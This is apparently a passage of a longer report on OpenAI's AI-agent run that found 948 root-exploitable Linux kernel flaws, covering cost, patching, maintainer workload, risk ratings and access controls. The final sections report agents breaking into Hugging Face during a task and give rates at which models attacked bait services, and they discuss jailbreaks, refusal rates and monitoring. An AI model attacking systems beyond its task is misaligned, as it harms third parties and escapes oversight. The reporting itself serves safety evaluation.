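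## What the run cost and how it compares with earlier models

The October run used $1,213,430 of API credits, according to Antipov's figures. The cost per result depends on which of the run's counts is used to calculate it.

| Result | Number | Total cost divided by number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced vulnerabilities | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
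| Distinct flaws that give root | 948 | $1,280 |

Most headlines use the figure in the last row, $1,279.99. Kovacs rounds it to $1,280, and Antipov drops the cents to give $1,279. The introduction to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) mistakenly calls it the cost per exploit, which would be $1,038. The body of the article correctly gives it as $1,279 per exploitable vulnerability, including the search, the validation, the exploit and the draft fix.

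Each row divides the same total cost, so none gives the cost of a single stage. The $526 per candidate, for example, includes the later cost of test programs, exploits and patches. Stopping the run after the analysts' 12 hours would have produced the list of 2,308 candidates for much less.

### What the $359 pays for

Gagarin0 also reports a much lower figure, $359, as the average cost of developing a successful exploit. This covers only the exploit agents' work, not the search, the validation or the patch.

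The 1,169 root exploits cost $359 each, or about $420,000 together, which was 35% of the run's total cost. That is $443 per distinct flaw, which is higher than the cost per exploit because some flaws had more than one exploit. The rest of the run cost $837 per flaw.

It is unclear whether "everything else" includes the exploit agents' failures. OpenAI may have divided all its spending on exploit work by the number of successes, in which case the $359 already covers failed attempts. But the phrase "developing a successful exploit" slightly favours the reading that it averaged only the successful attempts. Exploit work would then have cost a good deal more than $420,000. The agents got no root exploit from at least 555 of the reproduced vulnerabilities, and if each of those cost $359 too, the stage cost about $619,000, half the total. Failures may well cost more than successes, because an agent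 that succeeds can stop, while one that fails keeps going until it gives up or runs out of budget.

For a maintainer who has an old crash report and wants to know whether the bug is dangerous, $359 is a better guide to the cost than $1,280, because the flaw is already known. But the maintainer can't tell in advance whether an exploit is possible, and has to pay for the attempt even if it isn't.

### What the API cost leaves out

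The $1.2 million covers model usage in one run. It doesn't include the cost of OpenAI's earlier runs, such as the one in which 20 of 200 exploits used the wrong flaw.

OpenAI also had to pay people to build the pipeline. It has not published that cost, but ten engineers at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $1 million in three months. Adding all of that to the cost of the October run would nearly double the cost per flaw. Each run's share would be much smaller if OpenAI used the pipeline ten more times or on other software.

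Human review adds to these costs. If a reviewer who costs $150 an hour needs two hours to check each flaw, its exploit and its patch, the cost per flaw rises from $1,280 to $1,580. If the review takes a full eight-hour day, it costs $1,200, almost as much as the AI work. Review's share of the total cost will probably grow as models get cheaper, unless people come to trust the agents' patches enough to check them less thoroughly.

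The test machines were probably a minor expense. If testing each of the 2,308 candidates had taken 30 hours on a virtual machine rented at 20 cents an hour, the rent would have come to about $14,000, roughly 1% of the API cost.

OpenAI doesn't pay for the maintainers' time. Many kernel maintainers work for companies such as Red Hat, Intel and Google, which in effect pay for the hours their employees spend on OpenAI's reports. Others review patches in their free time.

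### List price and OpenAI's own cost

The model had no public price when the run took place. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. OpenAI presumably used these prices, or a draft of them, to calculate the $1.2 million.

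If a line of kernel code has about ten tokens, a model can read all 2.8 million lines once for about $560 at these prices. Reading them again can cost less, because OpenAI charges only $2 per million tokens for input that its servers have kept from a recent request. The run cost about 2,000 times as much as a single reading, so nearly all the money went on the agents reasoning about the code, returning to it, writing test programs and trying again when those failed.

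The run probably cost OpenAI less than the list price. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by further training GPT-6 Astra, and charges twice as much per token for it. Such training doesn't normally make a model bigger, so the two should need about the same chips and electricity to run. At Astra's prices, the same number of tokens would have cost about $607,000, or $640 per flaw.

One commenter under gagarin0's article estimated that the run really cost OpenAI about $25,000, a fiftieth of the API cost. The commenter made the estimate with an AI's help and conceded that only OpenAI knows the true number. The figure is a guess, and a fiftyfold difference is hard to believe without evidence.

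The list price may also be a reasonable estimate of what the run cost OpenAI. If its chips would otherwise have been serving paying customers, OpenAI gave up that revenue, however little it spent on electricity. The cost was much lower if the chips would have been idle. An approved customer who wants to repeat the search has to pay the list price either way.

The average cost is also a poor guide to the cost of further searching, because the scouts chose the most promising 7% of the kernel. At the same cost per line, searching the whole kernel would cost about $17 million. The total would probably be lower, since code with fewer flaws needs fewer exploits and patches, but each flaw would probably cost more than $1,280 to find.

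### What contest prizes can and cannot show

OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes at Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, two hacking contests that pay researchers for breaking into fully updated products with flaws they have found. Antipov reports that at those rates the 948 exploits would have a notional value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or about $20,000 to $70,000 each. The total is 16 to 55 times what the run cost. Antipov adds that nobody sold the exploits or paid prizes for them.

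The comparison with contest prizes does not give a usable estimate of what the 948 exploits are worth. Contest organisers can offer $20,000 for a Linux exploit because they expect to pay for only a few. At its Berlin contest in May 2025, Pwn2Own paid about $1.1 million for 28 flaws in many kinds of software. OpenAI's lower estimate is about 17 times that. Submitting 948 exploits for one product would use up the budget almost at once, and the organisers would cut the prize long before paying for them all.

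Contest rules would reduce the total further. Entrants get only a few attempts, so an exploit that usually crashes the machine may win nothing. Pwn2Own also pays less for a flaw that the product's maker already knows about. By the end of OpenAI's study, developers had fixed, were preparing to fix or were publicly discussing 403 of the 948 flaws. Counting only the other 545 lowers the range to between $10.9 million and $38.1 million, without allowing for any fall in the price per flaw.

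That price has probably begun to fall. According to TechSpot's figures, the number of CVE entries fixed in each kernel version has roughly quadrupled as AI systems report more flaws. A prize set when kernel exploits were rare is a poor measure of their value once several companies can produce them in bulk. Attackers might pay more for an exploit than a contest does, but they too would gain little from one more way to get root on a machine when they already had hundreds.

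The prizes are more useful as a rough guide to what human work costs. Suppose a specialist who costs $20,000 a month needs a month to find one flaw and write its exploit. Then 948 flaws would take 79 years of work and cost about $19 million, close to OpenAI's lower figure. On that assumption, the agents did the work for about a fifteenth of the price. The ratio depends on the estimate of one month per flaw, which is a guess, and some experts are much faster. It also leaves out the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output, but the agents would still be much cheaper if those people doubled OpenAI's costs.

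### The July run

A better comparison is OpenAI's own similar search in July 2026, which used GPT-5.6 Sol. That search cost about $514,000, according to gagarin0. Radar Digital gives the exact figure.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws that give root | 166 | 948 | 5.7 times as many |
| API cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 | 2.4 times as much |
| Cost per flaw | $3,095 | $1,280 | 59% lower |

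The October kernel was probably a little harder to exploit than the July one, though not enough to change the comparison much. Developers had spent three more months fixing it, as Radar Digital points out. If they had repaired all 166 of the July flaws, the October agents could not have found those again, but 166 is small next to 948. Developers were also fixing flaws that other people reported, and nobody has published how many of those would have given root. Meanwhile, they kept adding new code, some of which contains new flaws.

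### How much of the improvement came from the model

OpenAI credits the model for the increase, under the report heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities". The best support for this comes from the launch of GPT-6 Cyber. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber exploited the 948 flaws and that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited its 166 with the same research harness. The model that ran in October was therefore almost certainly GPT-6 Cyber. A harness is the software that starts the agents, gives them tools and passes their results along. If both runs used the same one, a redesigned pipeline can't explain the increase.

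Even with the same harness, a run can last longer or search more code. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much in October, so some of the extra flaws may have come from more searching. If the number of flaws rose in proportion to spending, GPT-5.6 Sol would have found about 392 with the October budget. More spending would then account for 226 of the 782 additional flaws, leaving 556 for the model and any other changes. The model's share is probably larger than that, because a search usually finds the easy flaws first and then finds fewer for each extra dollar.

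Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much the agents searched, because the two models may have had different prices. If GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much per token as GPT-6 Cyber, the October agents would have used only about 18% more tokens than the July agents. Almost the whole increase would then be due to what the model did with each token.

The real improvement may have been larger than 5.7 times. If the July run came before OpenAI tightened its check that each exploit used the right flaw, some of the 166 flaws may not have been exploitable.

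Scores on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a vulnerability it has been told about, help to separate the effect of the newer model generation from that of security training. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the security model of the older generation, scored 32.1%, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* reports that GPT-6 Astra, without the security training but in a version that refused fewer requests, scored 42.4%. The newer general model therefore beat the older security model by about ten points, and security training added another six. On FrontierCyber, a set of problems from the security company Irregular, Astra solved more than GPT-6 Cyber did.

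The newer generation therefore probably did more for the Linux result than the security training. The evidence is indirect, because ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw, while most of the Linux pipeline's early work was finding flaws. General models also often decline to write exploits, and if GPT-5.6 Sol did so in July, its 166 understates its ability.

OpenAI could settle most of this by rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol on the October kernel with as many tokens as GPT-6 Cyber had. A run with GPT-6 Astra would show what the security training added. The two runs together would probably cost less than $2 million at list prices.

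### Earlier AI results on the kernel

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, a 2025 article by Heelan, describes finding a single flaw in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. Heelan used OpenAI's o3 through the ordinary API, with no agents or tools. Heelan was already auditing that part of the kernel and chose it for the model to read, so a person did much of the scouts' work.

By 2026 AI systems were finding flaws with much wider effects. An AI system found Copy Fail in about an hour, and the flaw affected essentially every Linux distribution shipped since 2017, according to SC Media's *‘Copy Fail’ bug can obtain root privileges in Linux distributions since 2017*. Comparing that hour of scanning with $1,280 unfairly makes Copy Fail look far cheaper to find, because the flaw became famous for being exceptional and the hour leaves out any other searches that found nothing.

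In April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had written working LPE exploits for Linux and other operating systems without human help. Researchers at the security company Qualys then used the model to find RefluXFS, another kernel flaw that gives an attacker root access. Linux Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered* says the flaw could affect over 16 million systems.

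Anthropic's clearest cost figure is for a different operating system, OpenBSD, which is known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, that is at most $500 each, close to OpenAI's $526 per candidate. But most of Anthropic's findings may not give an attacker root access, and OpenAI's figure also includes the later work on exploits and patches, so the comparison is weak evidence of the relative cost of a Linux root exploit.

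OpenAI's results from June 2026 are closer in subject to the October run. GPT-5.5-Cyber scanned more than 30 million lines of the kernel, over ten times as many as the October agents studied, and produced 24 local privilege escalation exploits and 8 demonstrations of information leaks. The results came out around the launch of Patch the Planet, which OpenAI built with the security company Trail of Bits.

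The totals for June, July and October were 24, 166 and 948. Each is about six or seven times the one before, though the similar ratios are probably a coincidence. In June the model covered most of the kernel, presumably with far less work on each line, and the 24 are exploits, which may include repeats. The July system, about a month later, used a general model instead of a specialised one. A better model may explain part of the increase from June to July, but a more thorough search and half a million dollars of model usage probably explain more. OpenAI kept the harness the same only between July and October, so only that comparison gives much information about the models.

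## Reporting the flaws and getting the patches into Linux

By the time OpenAI published its results, it had sent the Linux developers details of 304 serious flaws, each with a candidate patch, according to the Japanese news site GIGAZINE. The other 644 were to follow after human review, through Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI pays security engineers to work with open-source projects.

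Once a maintainer accepts a patch, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still runs its development, has to merge it into the mainline kernel. Other developers then copy it into older kernel versions before it reaches most users.

### Public reports and private exploits

People who find a serious flaw usually tell the developers privately, so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists. The kernel has a private security mailing list for these reports. Once a fix is ready, the developers can hold it back for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, while distributions test it and prepare their updates.

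The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, and the developers release fixes for public bugs immediately. The reporter can describe the flaw on an open mailing list but should withhold the reproducer, the program that triggers it, until a maintainer asks for it privately. The developers added these rules in Linux 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

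The security team reasons that several researchers tend to find the same bug with AI, often on the same day. By then secrecy is of little use, and it shuts out developers who might have written a better fix. Something similar seems to have happened with the Firefox browser in May. Two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla repaired a flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had helped find. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). The withdrawals suggest that several contestants had been relying on the same flaw.

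The rule fits OpenAI's run less well, because OpenAI used a model that nobody outside the company had. For about 588 of the flaws, there was no public sign that anyone else knew of them. A few weeks of secrecy might have protected people from some of these flaws, but the private list could hardly have handled them all. According to the maintainers' figures in TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), the list used to receive two or three reports a week and in 2026 receives five to ten a day. At that rate, 304 reports are one to two months' worth.

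It is unclear whether OpenAI posted its 304 reports publicly. When the study ended, people were openly discussing 299 of the flaws, about as many as one would expect if it had. The similar numbers could be a coincidence, but if they aren't, most of those discussions began with OpenAI, and close to nine in ten of the 948 flaws could have been new.

### From the maintainer to the user's machine

When OpenAI reports a flaw, it has to list the affected kernel versions, describe the problem, explain how to reproduce it and name any special settings it depends on. The kernel's maintainers want a separate message for each flaw, unless the same people would fix several closely related ones in a single change. OpenAI's 304 flaws therefore require nearly as many conversations, and the developers may drop a report if the sender is slow to answer questions. If each conversation took OpenAI's staff an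 hour a week, the company would need about eight people working on them full-time.

On Thursday the driver's maintainer replies that the patch is in the wrong place. OpenAI sends a second version, which the maintainer accepts the following week and passes on to Torvalds with other networking fixes. Torvalds releases a test version of the next kernel every Sunday, so the patch could be in mainline within two weeks of the report. If the maintainer is on holiday or has forty other reports waiting, it can easily take a month longer.

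The run's timing was unlucky in this respect. Each development cycle begins with a merge window, about two weeks in which Torvalds accepts new features. On the usual schedule, the window for Linux 7.4 ran from about 18 October to 1 November, just after OpenAI's agents had finished searching. It led to the largest first test version in the kernel's history. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that AI may not be the only reason. Developers also expect 7.4 to be the next long-term release, which the kernel team supports for years, so they have a reason to get their work in now. Version 7.4 should come out in the second half of December, and any of OpenAI's repairs it includes will reach a great many machines without further effort.

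Most computers run a version of Linux older than mainline. A separate team of developers, which includes Greg Kroah-Hartman, copies fixes from mainline into the stable versions. Some stable versions are supported for only a few months. Support for version 7.1 ended in early September, about three months after its release and after 13 updates, and Kroah-Hartman told its users to move to 7.2, according to a post shared on his social media page. In a version that is several years old, the code around a fix may differ so much from mainline that someone has to rewrite the patch, which developers call backporting.

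Some fixes get lost at this stage. The security researcher Roi Nisimi searches for fixes that developers made in a project's main branch but not in the version people actually use, and calls the missing ones "backport gaps". In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) describes such searches as once very hard and now very easy. Attackers can presumably do them too. The kernel developers reduce the risk by requiring each proposed fix for an AI-found bug to name the earlier change that introduced the bug, so that anyone maintaining an old version can check whether it is affected.

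Each distribution then chooses which fixes to include. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1, which many large companies run, uses kernel 6.12, first released in November 2024. Staying on an older kernel keeps the system predictable, but Red Hat has to recognise which later fixes are worth copying into it. When an exploit for Copy Fail appeared earlier in 2026, the distributions had apparently received no warning, and nothing had distinguished the fix for it from the hundreds around it.

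The last delay is on the machine itself, because a new kernel normally has no effect until the computer restarts. A hospital or a bank may restart its servers only on a fixed date each month. Some distributions can patch a running kernel without a restart, though not for every kind of repair. In the example, a laptop that updates itself might have the fix about a month after OpenAI's report, but a home router whose maker has stopped issuing updates would never get it.

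### What a published fix gives away

Anyone can read the kernel's source code and every change to it, so a fix is public before most machines have it. The fix shows which lines were wrong and how the developer changed them, and a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from that. Attackers can then use this information against machines that don't yet have the fix.

Experts used to need days or weeks to work out an exploit from a fix, which gave most users time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can now turn public clues such as fixes into working exploits. If so, withholding a flaw's details protects people less, and projects need to release fixes faster. The Linux run supports this argument because most of its cost went to steps other than the successful exploits, and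 someone with a comparable model who starts from a published fix can skip most of the search.

Keeping the reproducers private still has some value because it stops people who can only run other people's exploits, and there are many more of them than people who can direct a capable agent. But it also means that volunteers on the public mailing list can't test a patch as thoroughly as a maintainer who has asked for the reproducer.

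Warning the distributions in advance would shorten the dangerous period. They have a private mailing list, but the kernel's security team strongly recommends that reporters not write to it until a maintainer has accepted a fix. The kernel team counts its seven days from when a fix is available, while the distributions count from the first message, even if there is no fix yet. A reporter who writes to both at once can therefore reach the distributions' deadline before the kernel team has a fix to release.

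Advance coordination can work when there are only a few flaws. On 21 October OpenAI said it had spent two months leading a response to critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw, and another firm, Wiz, had independently discovered the same problems. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections before the announcement.

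The kernel flaws are harder to handle this way. Cloudflare can block a malicious request before it reaches a website, but an LPE exploit runs on the machine itself, where no outside company can filter it. Two months of coordination for each of the 948 flaws is also not feasible.

### When a patch passes its test and is still wrong

A patch can stop the exploit that OpenAI tested it against and still be wrong. For example, if the exploit depends on an unusual request to the kernel, a patch could block it by making the kernel refuse that request. The faulty code would still be there, and another request might reach it. The patch could also break a backup program that makes the same request legitimately, stopping backups on every updated machine that relies on that program. Torvalds has insisted for decades that a kernel update must not break programs that worked before, so a maintainer who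 noticed the problem would reject the patch.

The networking developer who added the request in 2014 because a customer needed it probably knows about the backup program, but an agent with access only to the kernel's source may have no information about it. This is one reason the kernel developers prefer to discuss bugs in public. They warn that a small closed group is more likely to miss legitimate uses and has fewer ways to test a fix.

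Under the rules for AI-assisted reports, the reporter should include a fix. In the kernel developers' view, "Many AI tools are actually better at writing code than evaluating it." The reporter has to test the fix before sending it and prepare it so that a maintainer can merge it directly. According to the Linux kernel documentation, even a wrong fix can save the maintainer a lot of time because it helps explain the bug.

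OpenAI also treats its agents' patches as unfinished. *Daybreak* (2026), the company's June announcement of new security tools, describes models that develop and test patches and prepare evidence for people to review. Codex Security is OpenAI's product for scanning and repairing code. According to the announcement, people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. Most of those 500,000 fixes may well be sound, but an automatic check can miss a problem like the broken backup program.

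The Linux maintainers' decisions will be the best measure of the patches' quality. The figures OpenAI published with its report stop at the end of the study, when mainline contained fixes for 61 of the flaws, and they do not show how many patches the maintainers had rejected. A rising number of repaired flaws would not show that the patches were good, because a maintainer can reject the agents' patch and write a better one. More useful figures would be how many patches went in as OpenAI sent them, how many the maintainers changed first and how many they replaced. A high share of replacements would mean that the agents were much better at finding flaws than at repairing them.

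### Why the number of CVEs says little about danger

Each of the 948 flaws will probably get a CVE identifier when its fix is released. Developers already fix nearly 2,000 flaws in each kernel version, so by CVE count alone, the 948 would equal about half of one version's total, or a busy month's worth.

The kernel has so many CVEs partly because its developers assign them very freely. Since 2024 the kernel has had its own team for assigning them, separate from the security team that handles urgent reports. The CVE team assigns one to almost any fixed bug that might affect someone's security. Kernel developers cannot know how people use their code, and a crash that annoys a laptop user could be dangerous in a patient monitor. The number of CVEs therefore depends mainly on how many bugs the developers have fixed, and it can rise while the kernel gets safer.

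In July, Sultan (2026) sorted all 481 kernel CVEs published in a little over three weeks by their severity and by how many real systems they exposed (*Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*). None justified an emergency update for users in general, but a few were urgent for particular users, such as companies that run strangers' virtual machines on certain AMD processors.

Many administrators do not have time to work this out. The kernel team once published 432 CVEs in two days, and each company's own staff have to determine which of them affect its systems, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days*. Kroah-Hartman has pushed back against complaints about the volume. He has long advised people to install every stable update instead of picking out individual fixes. The number of CVEs hardly matters to anyone who follows that advice, but it matters a great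 deal to a company like Red Hat, whose customers pay it to choose which fixes to include.

The flaws OpenAI reported differ from most kernel CVEs because each has a working root exploit, but a CVE entry doesn't have to mention that. The kernel's security team keeps exploits and reporters' names confidential unless the reporter agrees to release them. OpenAI could help administrators by publishing a list of the CVEs for which it has exploits. Attackers could use the same list to decide which fixes to study first, so publishing it would be safer after the main distributions have released their updates.

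### What the extra reports do to the maintainers

The maintainers' complaints about AI have changed over the past year. At first, many of the reports were wrong. In a March interview, Kroah-Hartman said this had changed about a month earlier and the developers were now getting real reports. He could not explain why.

Real reports take longer to deal with than obvious nonsense. In April the kernel developer Willy Tarreau proposed the new rules for AI-assisted reports, after the security team began receiving far more messages than it needed. He explained that reports nobody has checked by hand often lack context, contain speculation about the consequences and waste the maintainers' time, while those whose sender has verified both the problem and the fix are usually good enough (quoted in Greg KH, 2026). Tarreau (2026) also suggested that reporters stop copying the security team into messages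 to larger groups of maintainers, who can manage without its help, and Kroah-Hartman approved this change.

The resulting rules suggest what was wrong with the reports that had been arriving. Reporters should put the important facts at the top, write in plain text and leave out theoretical consequences. They should not contact maintainers about drivers for very old hardware that hardly anyone still uses. Reports that don't meet these rules may get no answer.

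In May Torvalds called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". By the end of the summer, ordinary development was overloaded too. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one networking queue for Linux 7.3 were low-priority changes driven by AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

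OpenAI's reports should be much better than these. The pipeline produces most of what the rules require, including a tested reproducer, a proposed fix and a plain statement of what an attacker gains. If a maintainer needs 16 hours to investigate and repair a serious flaw from a vague description, but only three to check a good report and its patch, good reports would reduce the work for OpenAI's 304 flaws from about 4,900 hours to about 900.

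But the maintainers had not planned to spend those 900 hours. OpenAI's agents can write another three hundred reports in days, while the number of people Torvalds trusts to judge networking changes stays about the same. The work is also unevenly spread. If a fifth of the 948 flaws were in networking, Kicinski and the other networking maintainers would have about 190 patches to review on top of the 648, an increase of almost 30%. They could leave a cleanup patch for the next version, but they would have to put a fix for a flaw with a working root exploit ahead of other work.

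The extra work is still worth doing. The flaws were in the kernel before OpenAI looked, and it is better to repair them before criminals use them than after. The maintainers' objection applies most strongly to the pace of the reports, which OpenAI can control. OpenAI was sensible to start with the 304 serious flaws, and it could send the rest at whatever rate each group of maintainers can handle. A slower rate leaves people exposed for longer to anyone who finds the same flaws, so the least urgent reports should be the ones that wait.

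Maintainers can also remove code. Earlier in 2026 they deleted a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, a digital telephone technology from the 1980s, which together had contained dozens of CVEs, according to TechSpot. Deletion takes little review and prevents future reports about the same code. It probably won't help with many of OpenAI's flaws, because the exploits worked on an ordinary desktop system, and people use most of what such a system enables.

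Torvalds was a little more hopeful on 8 November, four days after OpenAI's report. In the announcement *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) wrote that AI had driven much of the week's repair work, and he proposed to stop mentioning it because people could take it for granted. He did not name OpenAI. Alexei Starovoitov maintains BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, and Torvalds passed on his claim that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but he saw a sign that the situation might be starting to improve.

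BPF's progress seems to have taken a lot of work from very few people. Starovoitov's name is on 40 of the changes in that one test version, some of them new tests. Other parts of the kernel may not have anyone who can do that. OpenAI had also probably not yet sent most of its 644 remaining reports when the claim was made, so the balance in BPF could easily reverse for a while.

### Patch the Planet

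In June, months before the October run, OpenAI announced the Patch the Planet programme and called patching the new bottleneck. "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," it wrote. The programme's researchers first ask a project's maintainers how they want to receive reports. According to SiliconANGLE, a human security engineer then reviews every finding before the maintainers see it.

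More than 30 projects had agreed to take part by June. In the first five days the researchers found hundreds of issues, and the projects merged dozens of patches. That is a small share, but five days is a short time, and OpenAI said many of the other issues were still in private disclosure. The programme seems particularly well suited to a project with three maintainers and no security staff. The kernel is much larger and already has a security team, so its developers may gain less from having another group sort reports.

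The programme gives participating projects AI subscriptions and credits to help them sort reports and review code. These should save the maintainers some time, but a person still has to take responsibility for each change to the kernel. OpenAI could do more by paying experienced kernel developers to review the patches and backport them to the long-term versions. At $150 an hour, the 900 hours of review estimated earlier would cost $135,000, about a ninth of the API cost OpenAI reported for the run.

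## Who may use the model and what the result means for attackers

To repeat the October search, a kernel maintainer would need $1.2 million and OpenAI's permission. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of Daybreak Red. This access programme is for approved people and organisations whose work includes writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's consent. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the remaining Daybreak Red customers should get the model over the coming weeks, though OpenAI has not given a date, according to EconoTimes. Until then, they can use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber.

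### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging how dangerous a model could be and what protections it needs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
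- Given only a general goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI's models reached the Critical level quickly. In December 2025 the company was planning as if each new model might reach High, the level below, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, the general model it later used to make GPT-6 Cyber. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

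The evidence for Astra's rating came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must write exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, where it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert-led tests are more convincing because the definition of Critical is about unknown flaws. In those tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also got from an ordinary account to root on a hardened operating system.

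Outside testing also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But according to Riley, neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

OpenAI announced Astra's rating about six weeks before the Linux run, so the run can't have influenced it. The run may have counted towards the rating of GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI hardly needed it, because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with extra security training and fewer refusals and was unlikely to be rated lower. EconoTimes reports both the rating and the Linux result without linking them. The run alone would be incomplete evidence, because all 948 flaws are of one kind and in one piece of software, while the first condition covers flaws of every severity in many systems.

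The July run raises doubt about the previous generation's lower rating. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but did not reach Critical. Yet in July the same model produced root exploits for 166 distinct flaws when it ran in OpenAI's pipeline. The rating may still have been right, since an LPE is only one part of an attack. But the model evidently did more in the pipeline than "pieces of exploits" would suggest, and a serious attacker would also build a pipeline.

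### Why security models refuse less

To prevent misuse of its general models, OpenAI uses separate software to block requests that look dangerous and trains the models themselves to refuse them. Both safeguards can also block legitimate work, because a maintainer checking whether a flaw is serious may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

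OpenAI responded by dividing Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the screening software. Daybreak Red gives them models trained to refuse less and to do better at specialised security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as those for help with privilege escalation.

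| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference to how often these requests were refused, so nearly all the refusals came from the model itself. A maintainer with Daybreak Blue could use GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws and test patches, but would rarely get it to write an exploit.

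The table measures willingness, because a request counts as completed when the model responds to it, so it does not show that GPT-5.6-Cyber was 63 times as good at security work as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found the security model better at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but the general model did best on the standard version of ExploitBench. The general model also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the security model's shorter reports.

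The gap in ability between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra also seems modest. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better at most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks.

Anyone can use Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Much of the protection against misuse therefore depends on Astra's refusals and the screening around it. OpenAI tested the refusals with jailbreaks, requests designed to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who rewords a request ten times may well get an answer eventually. But a search like the Linux run takes many thousands of requests, so occasional answers are far less useful to an attacker than a model that nearly always helps.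 Repeated attempts also give OpenAI more chances to notice and close the account.

### Checks on approved customers

Daybreak Red customers must verify their identity and protect their accounts with measures such as multifactor authentication. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from networks it has approved. Since 1 September, individual Daybreak members have also needed hardware security keys, small devices used to confirm who is logging in. These measures matter because a criminal who steals an approved account can use a model that refuses few requests while appearing to be a trusted customer.

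OpenAI also has to keep the model itself from attacking other systems. In July, agents in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while working on a task. OpenAI built a test for GPT-6 Cyber that gives the model a very hard task and surrounds it with other services that are easy to break into. GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions and in none with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked them in 5.51% of runs without the instructions.

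A rate of 0.07% is low, but a large search uses many agents. If 5,000 of them faced similar temptations without the instructions, three or four would go out of bounds. In the Linux run, the agent that wrote an exploit for QEMU was a borderline case. OpenAI therefore also monitors what the model does. For high-risk requests, the model has to check in with OpenAI more often, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

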